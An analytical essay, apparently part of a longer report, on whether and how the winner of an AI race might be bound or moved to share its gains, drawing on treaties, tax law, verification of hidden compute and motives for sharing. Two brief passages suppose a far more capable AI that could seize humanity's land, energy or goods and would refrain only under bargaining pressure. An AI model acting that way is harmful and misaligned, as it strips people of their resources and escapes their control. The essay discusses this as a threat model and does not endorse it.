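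Requiring universal coverage also gives every firm a veto. If each of the six leading American developers had an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all six would sign would be only 53%. Adding the five best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, with the same odds, would lower that to 31%. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because nine of those states, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

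A lower threshold makes a single refusal less damaging, but it can still give one party a lot of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by developed countries that had together produced 55% of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, which had produced 36%, rejected it in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

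Later entrants are harder to deal with, because a threshold measures who has joined at one moment, and a laboratory founded a week later owes nothing. The signatories could agree that their pledges lapse if an uncommitted rival catches up, but then the pledges would disappear just when the race was closest. A signatory that regretted its pledge could also escape it by helping a friendly start-up become that rival. If the pledges don't lapse, the signatories face the unfair competition that the threshold was meant to prevent.

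Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their thresholds require. He infers that thresholds usually help willing countries act together, but do less to stop others from free-riding.

### Shareholders who insure one another

A commenter in an online forum discussion of the Windfall Clause suggested presenting it to shareholders as insurance. Any given firm is more likely to lose to a rival than to win, so its shareholders might welcome a promise that the winner will compensate the losers.

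Suppose four firms each have a 25% chance of winning, and a share *s* of the prize is again worth √*s* to whoever gets it. Without insurance, each firm's prospects are worth 0.25. Now suppose the winner keeps half the prize, gives a tenth to the public and divides the rest equally among the three losers. Each firm's prospects are then worth about 0.45, so all four gain despite the public's share. But a firm with a 60% chance of winning would refuse, because its prospects would fall from 0.60 to 0.57.

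The plan would appeal most to founders and employees whose wealth is mainly in one company. An investment fund that owns shares in all four firms is already insured, and Microsoft is partly insured through its stake in OpenAI. Someone replied on the forum that antitrust law might forbid the arrangement. A regulator could reasonably object that a firm has less reason to compete if it will be paid for losing.

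The commenter acknowledged that insurance alone would justify sharing only among shareholders, and compared it to deposit insurance. In the commenter's account, banks accepted deposit insurance because it was good for business, and governments then made it compulsory to stop free-riding. Governments could also make a similar scheme compulsory for AI firms, but the scheme would then no longer depend on every firm's consent.

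### Binding states that refuse

A rule of customary international law can bind states that have not signed a treaty, but it forms only when states widely follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states that the rule would affect most. It accepted that such a rule could form quickly.

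No state has yet had an AI windfall to share, so there is no state practice to support a customary legal rule. Voluntary aid would not create one either, because a donor that gives out of generosity or self-interest doesn't believe the law requires it. Such a rule would most affect the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, and China, whose official texts mostly contain suggestions and encouragement.

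Even if a custom of sharing gains formed, the United States could probably avoid being bound by it. Under the persistent objector rule, a custom does not bind a state that openly opposed it while it was forming and has continued to do so. In 1951 the International Court of Justice found that a supposed ten-mile limit on the lines countries may draw across bays would not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. The rule has an exception for the most fundamental norms, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, but a duty to share profits is far from having that status. When American officials reject a sharing duty today, they therefore also strengthen the country's legal defence against one.

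The UN Security Council can act faster. All UN members must carry out its binding decisions, and it has sometimes used this power to make general rules. In 2001 it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and in 2004 it ordered them to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

The UN Security Council has taken a share of a country's income before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council required Iraq to pay up to 30% of its oil export revenue into a compensation fund, and later reduced the share. By 2022 the fund had paid out about $52 billion. But Iraq had started a war and lost it, and the money compensated for the damage. To take a share of an AI company's income, the Council would first have to find that the company's refusal to share threatened international peace, which would be hard to justify unless the company's AI had become a danger.

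Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto a decision to impose a sharing duty. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. If the United States and China agreed, the Council could impose the duty on a winner elsewhere, but it could not impose it on either of them against its will.

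### National laws that take a share

A national legislature can require a company to share its gains without the company's consent. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue hand over half its stock to a public fund. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public owned half of the AI business and no part of the others.

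The bill deals with later entrants better than any pledge does, because a new company would owe the tax within 90 days of meeting the definition. Most existing companies also could not escape the tax by moving their legal headquarters abroad, because they would still owe it if they were managed from the United States or kept mostly the same shareholders. If all the American developers stayed, coverage would be at least 81%, based on the June forecast.

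The tax would miss some of those who might build advanced AI first. A laboratory that sold nothing until it had built transformative AI would owe nothing until then, and the tax would not apply to a government project. The anti-avoidance rule might not cover engineers who left to found a company abroad with new investors. The Center Square reported that analysts had warned the bill would drive AI companies offshore.

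The law would also mostly benefit Americans. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. That annual payout, $350 billion, would come to about $43 each if spread over the whole world. Foreigners might even lose from the law, because a tax on half of every holding would presumably halve the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which is meant to benefit humanity.

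In a poll of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported the transfer, or 64% when the question mentioned Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by January 2027. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge such a law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

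President Trump has discussed voluntary government stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. Companies could decline to take part, so voluntary stakes, like pledges, could leave some developers uncovered.

### Taxing what the home country leaves untaxed

The global minimum tax shows how other countries can collect tax when a company's home country won't. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate.

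Suppose a group earns $100 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring some deductions, it owes a further 10%, or $10 billion. The country where it earned the profit can collect this first, and if it doesn't, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect the money, for example by refusing tax deductions to its local subsidiaries. The countries that apply the rule divide the money according to their shares of the group's employees and tangible assets, weighted equally. A country with 30% of the employees and 10% of the assets in those countries would get 20%, or $2 billion.

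Governments could set a charge on very large AI profits, payable to a global fund. If the developer's home country refused to collect it, other governments could do so without the consent of the developer or its government.

The first difficulty is the size of the charge. Under the Windfall Clause's rates, a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe $251 billion. If the European Union alone tried to collect it, and the company earned a sixth of its profits there, the charge would take 63% of its European profits, and the company might prefer to leave. If more countries took part, each would have to take a smaller share of the profits earned within its borders.

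The United States has also shown how a country can get its companies exempted from such a rule. In January 2025 Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the tax. The wider group of more than 140 countries approved the exemption in January 2026, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. American companies still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned there, but other countries can no longer use the backstop against them.

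The exemption covers all the leading American AI developers. It suggests that a duty can bind a powerful country's companies without that country's consent only while the country is unwilling or unable to retaliate.

### Finding a hidden programme

Nobody can tax or inspect a project they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verifying an AI agreement into watching known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail as violations require less hardware.

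Public records account for most chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain roughly a million chips at most.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it draws 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling units on a data centre with 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

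A hidden site with 100,000 H100 chips would probably be too small to reach advanced AI first. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, the chips could do about two thirds of the computation that went into Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, that amount is now about 7% of what the largest run uses. A hidden laboratory would need a much more efficient training method, or a stolen model, to make up the difference. A million chips would be enough to compete, but they would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces.

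*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden programme would have only the chips it already had, and these would soon be out of date. But most of the methods the paper describes still need years of research and development.

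People who work on a secret programme may reveal it sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even a secretive state project employs many people, from AI researchers to the technicians who maintain the cooling. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to being ready for use, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

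Inspectors would then need a right to enter sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows whether a major power would open a secret military site.

A sharing treaty is easier to verify than a ban on AI research. Scher cites a finding that about half the new techniques behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, which is too few for inspectors to find. Inspectors for a sharing treaty could ignore these experiments and look only for projects large enough to reach advanced AI first.

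### Which conditions hold today

Universal coverage would need all of the following, whichever legal route governments chose.

| Condition | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| The United States and China each accept a sharing duty or impose one on their developers | No |
| The duty covers developers founded later | No, though the Sanders bill would cover new American companies |
| The duty covers government and military projects | No |
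| The duty survives if one party leaves | No such agreement exists |
| Other countries can collect from a winner that refuses to pay | Barely; the minimum tax has a backstop, but American groups are exempt |
| Inspectors can find any hidden project large enough to win | Partly; very large sites are hard to hide, but no inspectors have a right to enter them |

The United States and China could meet the first two conditions without a treaty if each passed a law for its own developers, and those laws would cover most of the likely winners. Neither law would do much to make a government share the gains if it kept the winning AI for itself, because it would have to collect the money from itself.

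## Why a winner that promised nothing might still share

The conditions for universal coverage mostly do not hold, so a winner that had promised nothing would probably decide for itself whether to share its gains. It might have selfish, political or moral reasons to share, but several of them would weaken as it grew stronger.

### How little sharing might cost

An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing. Suppose a country's yearly output rises 200-fold, from $30 trillion (roughly that of the United States) to $6 quadrillion. Its wellbeing then rises by ln(200), or about 5.3. Giving away a share *s* of the new output lowers its wellbeing by −ln(1 − *s*). The table compares this country with one that values every dollar equally.

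| Share given away | Part of the gain lost, logarithmic utility | Part of the gain lost, every dollar valued equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |

Five percent of $6 quadrillion would pay everyone outside the country nearly $38,000 a year. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, reach a similar figure for everyone in the world, which would require world output to double about six times. They argue that it might not matter much whether an extremely rich state gave away 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grew 100-fold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people who own nothing as well off as they are today, and that Americans already redistribute about 27% of income through government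 and charity.

Because sharing would cost the winner so little, even a very weak motive could be enough. But the winner would still need some motive, since one that cared about nobody else and feared nobody would gain nothing by giving up even 1%. Under logarithmic utility, a ruler who valued a stranger's wellbeing a billionth as much as their own would start giving once they were a billion times richer than the stranger. A ruler who personally controlled $6 quadrillion a year would be six trillion times richer than someone living on $1,000 a year.

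The argument fails for a winner whose wants never run out, as the right-hand column shows. *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, points out that even selfish wants can be endless. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that the years a person could live may rise almost in proportion to the resources they control. Moral wants can be just as open-ended. A founder who hoped to fill the universe with happy people might see each dollar spent on Kenya as a dollar taken from that goal, and so give less than a founder who only wanted a comfortable life.

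COVID-19 vaccines tested whether rich countries would share when sharing cost them little. In May 2021 economists at the International Monetary Fund proposed a $50 billion plan to vaccinate at least 40% of the people in every country by the end of the year and 60% by mid-2022. That was less than 0.1% of rich countries' yearly output, and the economists expected the plan to add $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025. By the end of 2021 about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses that year but delivered fewer than 1 billion, and it did not get close to 2 billion until the end of 2023.

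Covid vaccine doses were scarce in 2021 even though money was plentiful, and governments served their own citizens first. A winner could face the same shortage with AI if it had too few chips to meet demand at home. It might share generously once it had built more, but workers abroad could lose their jobs years before then.

### Fear of what the losers could do

A winner might also share to prevent revolt, sabotage or war. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humanity and a much more capable AI, and notes that the stronger side could instead be the people who control an AI. Bargaining guarantees the weaker side only what it would get if the talks failed. That can be less than it had before AI existed, because the stronger side may be able to take the weaker side's land or energy.

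In Mohseni's model, if the winner no longer needs anything from anyone else, a bargain can leave the others better off than before only if they can threaten enough damage. That damage, as a fraction of the winner's potential output, must exceed the share of resources they need to live as well as they used to. If AI has made resources 100 times as productive, they need 1%. A credible threat to destroy $2 trillion a year would then be enough against a winner that could produce $100 trillion, since it amounts to 2%. Against a winner that could produce $6 quadrillion, the same threat amounts to 0.03%, which would be enough only if resources had become more than 3,000 times as productive in the others' hands.

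This motive is therefore likely to be strongest soon after the victory, and would favour countries that can do serious harm. Russia could bargain with its nuclear weapons, but Kenya has nothing comparable. A frightened winner might also disarm its rivals instead of sharing with them. The rivals would have reason to expect this, because a power that is still growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. They might therefore attack while they still could.

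A winner that still needed other people's work would have a more peaceful reason for restraint. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a patient superintelligent AI might pay in advance for goods it could otherwise steal. People who expect to be robbed have little reason to produce anything, so an AI that will want more goods later does better by leaving them something. But this incentive protects only people who make things the winner wants.

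The Marshall Plan is probably the best example of prudent sharing. Between 1948 and 1951 the United States gave western Europe about $13.3 billion, mostly as grants. This was about 1.1% of American output over those years, roughly five times the share of national income it spent on foreign aid in 2024. Congress approved the plan weeks after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. Many of its supporters wanted to keep communism out of western Europe and restore markets for American exports, and the plan had no equivalent for Africa or Latin America.

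Dennis and colleagues think states leading in AI might share its benefits for similar reasons, such as getting partners to help enforce export controls. This motive depends on having a rival. American aid fell from 0.21% of national income in 1990 to 0.09% in 1997, after the Soviet Union collapsed, although Congress was also trying to cut the budget deficit. A country that had won the AI race outright would have even less reason to pay for allies.

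### Legitimacy at home

Most rulers depend on voters, officials and soldiers, who might not tolerate a few people keeping everything. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that a powerful country also needs educated workers, who demand democracy and then a share of the wealth once they have enough power. A country whose AI did all the work would not need them. Bostrom and colleagues add that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without wide support and keep more of the national output for itself.

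Legitimacy would therefore matter most to a government that could still lose an election, and least to a ruler with an automated army. Even an elected government would mainly have to satisfy its own citizens. The United States spent about 0.22% of its national income on foreign aid in 2024, and in 2025 it closed its main aid agency. If a country with an annual output of $6 quadrillion gave away the same share, people abroad would receive about $1,700 each per year. That would lift almost everyone out of extreme poverty, but voters who supported aid cuts at today's incomes might also support them at much higher incomes.

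### Altruism

The winner might share because it wants to help. Forethought's essay estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. It estimates that they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Billionaires can already buy almost anything, so their giving is little reason to expect that greater wealth alone would make a winner much more generous.

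Still, 6% of an enormous income could be enough if it reached the right people. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a case in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double about 16 times before that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. In an economy that doubled every few months, this would take only a few years. But much of today's philanthropy stays in the donor's own country, and a winner's giving might too.

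Several winners might share more readily than one. *Moral public goods* imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. A noble who gives away $1 alone gets about a cent's worth of satisfaction. If a tax makes all thousand nobles give $1, each gets about $10 worth of satisfaction, so they would all vote for the tax even though none of them would donate alone. A company with thousands of rich shareholders could be in the same position and might adopt a sharing rule that binds them all, whereas a single owner has nobody to match the gift.

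The character of the winner would also matter. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions that saved lives. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from other practitioners for more than three generations to protect their business. After a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let every carmaker use it without paying royalties. Sharing the belt cost Volvo some income, but the company could still sell cars. The forceps gave the Chamberlens much of their advantage over competitors, and AI could be just as central to a winner's power.

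Moral arguments also differ in how much a winner that accepts them would have to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the case from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met. Bostrom and colleagues offer a reason to share beyond that point. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still bears part of the risk that it causes a disaster, so fairness entitles her to part of the gains if it goes well. On this view, a winner that had raced ahead without asking anyone would owe the most.

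### What the losers could still trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In Ord's example, Paul gives up meat, a small sacrifice for him, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight global poverty. Both think the trade makes the world better.

People who lost the AI race could make similar trades with the winner. A winner that cared about animals could pay 8 billion people $1,000 a year each to stop eating meat, which would cost about 0.13% of $6 quadrillion. The losers could also offer to recognise the winner's authority, or to use their remaining land and resources in ways it liked.

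Each side must prefer the trade to what would happen without it. A winner that could ban meat by force would not need to pay people to give it up. Before paying, a winner would also have to believe that people would otherwise keep eating meat. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and considers it very hard to check. These trades are therefore most likely with a winner that respects other people's property and choices, perhaps because its own laws still require it to.

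Forethought's essay is more hopeful about cases where two groups want different things. If one group wanted to turn the Milky Way into a pleasant version of ordinary life, and another wanted to fill every other galaxy with as much happiness as possible, each could get nearly everything it wanted. But if both groups always want more resources, for different purposes, neither is likely to gain much from a compromise. Advanced AI could make deals easier to find and enforce, but it could also make threats more effective. For example, a winner might threaten to mistreat animals unless the people who cared about them handed over their remaining resources.

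### What the winner would have agreed to

Before anyone had won, the eventual winner would probably have accepted a deal to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with logarithmic utility. Two powers each have a 50% chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources and a 50% chance of being left with 1. To each of them, that gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed even split of 5,000 each.

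The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair rules are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. On this view, a winner that kept everything would be breaking rules it would have chosen before it knew it would win.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but nobody made an offer, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Defenders of Rawls can reply that the veil of ignorance is a way to find out what is fair, not evidence that anyone consented. This is a good reply, but it gives a winner a reason to share only if the winner already wants to be fair.

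The answer also depends on how much of its own knowledge the winner has to set aside. In Forethought's example, a power that knew it had more than about a 92% chance of winning would have refused an even split. A real negotiator would have known those odds, which Rawls's veil of ignorance would hide.

Some decision theorists think that even a selfish winner could have a reason to honour a deal it never made. They often start from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and the being asks a person for $100. If it had landed heads, the being would have given that person $10,000, but only if it predicted that they would pay the $100 on tails.

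By ordinary causal reasoning, people should refuse to pay, because paying cannot change how the coin landed. But before the toss, someone sure to pay could expect an average gain of $4,950, compared with nothing for someone sure to refuse. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai also proposed in 2009, people should follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned how things turned out, so they should pay.

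Similarly, a winner that hands over half of its 10,000 units loses about 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. If it had lost the race, an equally generous rival would have raised it from 1 unit to 5,000, a gain of about 8.5. But this gives the winner a selfish reason to share only if the rival would have shared because it correctly predicted that the winner would do the same. Governments cannot predict each other that well, but AI systems that could inspect one another's code might come closer.

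Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) makes an argument that doesn't need the predictor. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains other civilisations, and some of their winners may reason much as this one does. This winner's decision to share would then be evidence that those winners share too, perhaps with losers who hold this winner's values. Suppose this winner values another winner's sharing three times as much as what it gives up by sharing. Sharing is then worthwhile, on average, if choosing it raises the probability that the other winner shares by more than about 33 percentage points.

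This argument also fails under causal reasoning, because the winner cannot affect a civilisation it will never meet and so does better by keeping everything, whatever the others decide. To act on it, even someone who accepts Oesterheld's theory would need to believe the universe is vast, know roughly what distant winners value, and expect those values to favour the losers on Earth. The argument might persuade a founder or an AI that already takes such theories seriously, but it is unlikely to persuade a finance ministry.

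### Sharing wealth without sharing power

A winner could make everyone rich and still decide everything. Giving away 10% of their money would leave them 10% poorer, but if they gave away 10% of the votes, they would still win every vote with the other 90%. Giving away more than half the votes could end their control, and with it their ability to protect their remaining wealth. The fact that a winner can share some of what they have with little loss is therefore a much weaker reason to share power than to share money.

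Power matters to the recipients because a winner that can pay everyone $38,000 a year can also stop paying. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argued that "property is power", since the rich can use what they have to take more, for instance by paying for favourable laws. The post proposes giving everyone a share of the resources in space that they would never be allowed to sell. In the 1990s ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, but many sold them cheaply and a few people ended up in control. A ban on sales would prevent that, but it would not stop a winner from taking the resources by force. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive such a transition.

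Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people want only a modest amount of power and would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's. A winner could therefore satisfy most people by guaranteeing them basic rights, as long as it could not later take them away.

The United States had a chance to share power after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

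Meanwhile, the United States kept its advantage. In August 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets so tightly that even Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb, lost access. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer anyone, which is somewhat reassuring, though in the early years it had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. It also expected the monopoly to end, which gave it a selfish reason to seek international control. A permanent winner would not have that reason.

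The United States' treatment of its defeated enemies after World War II shows that a winner can share wealth while sharing much less of its military power. It helped West Germany and Japan become two of the richest countries in the world. More than eighty years after the war, Germany and Japan still have no nuclear weapons of their own, and American troops are stationed in both.
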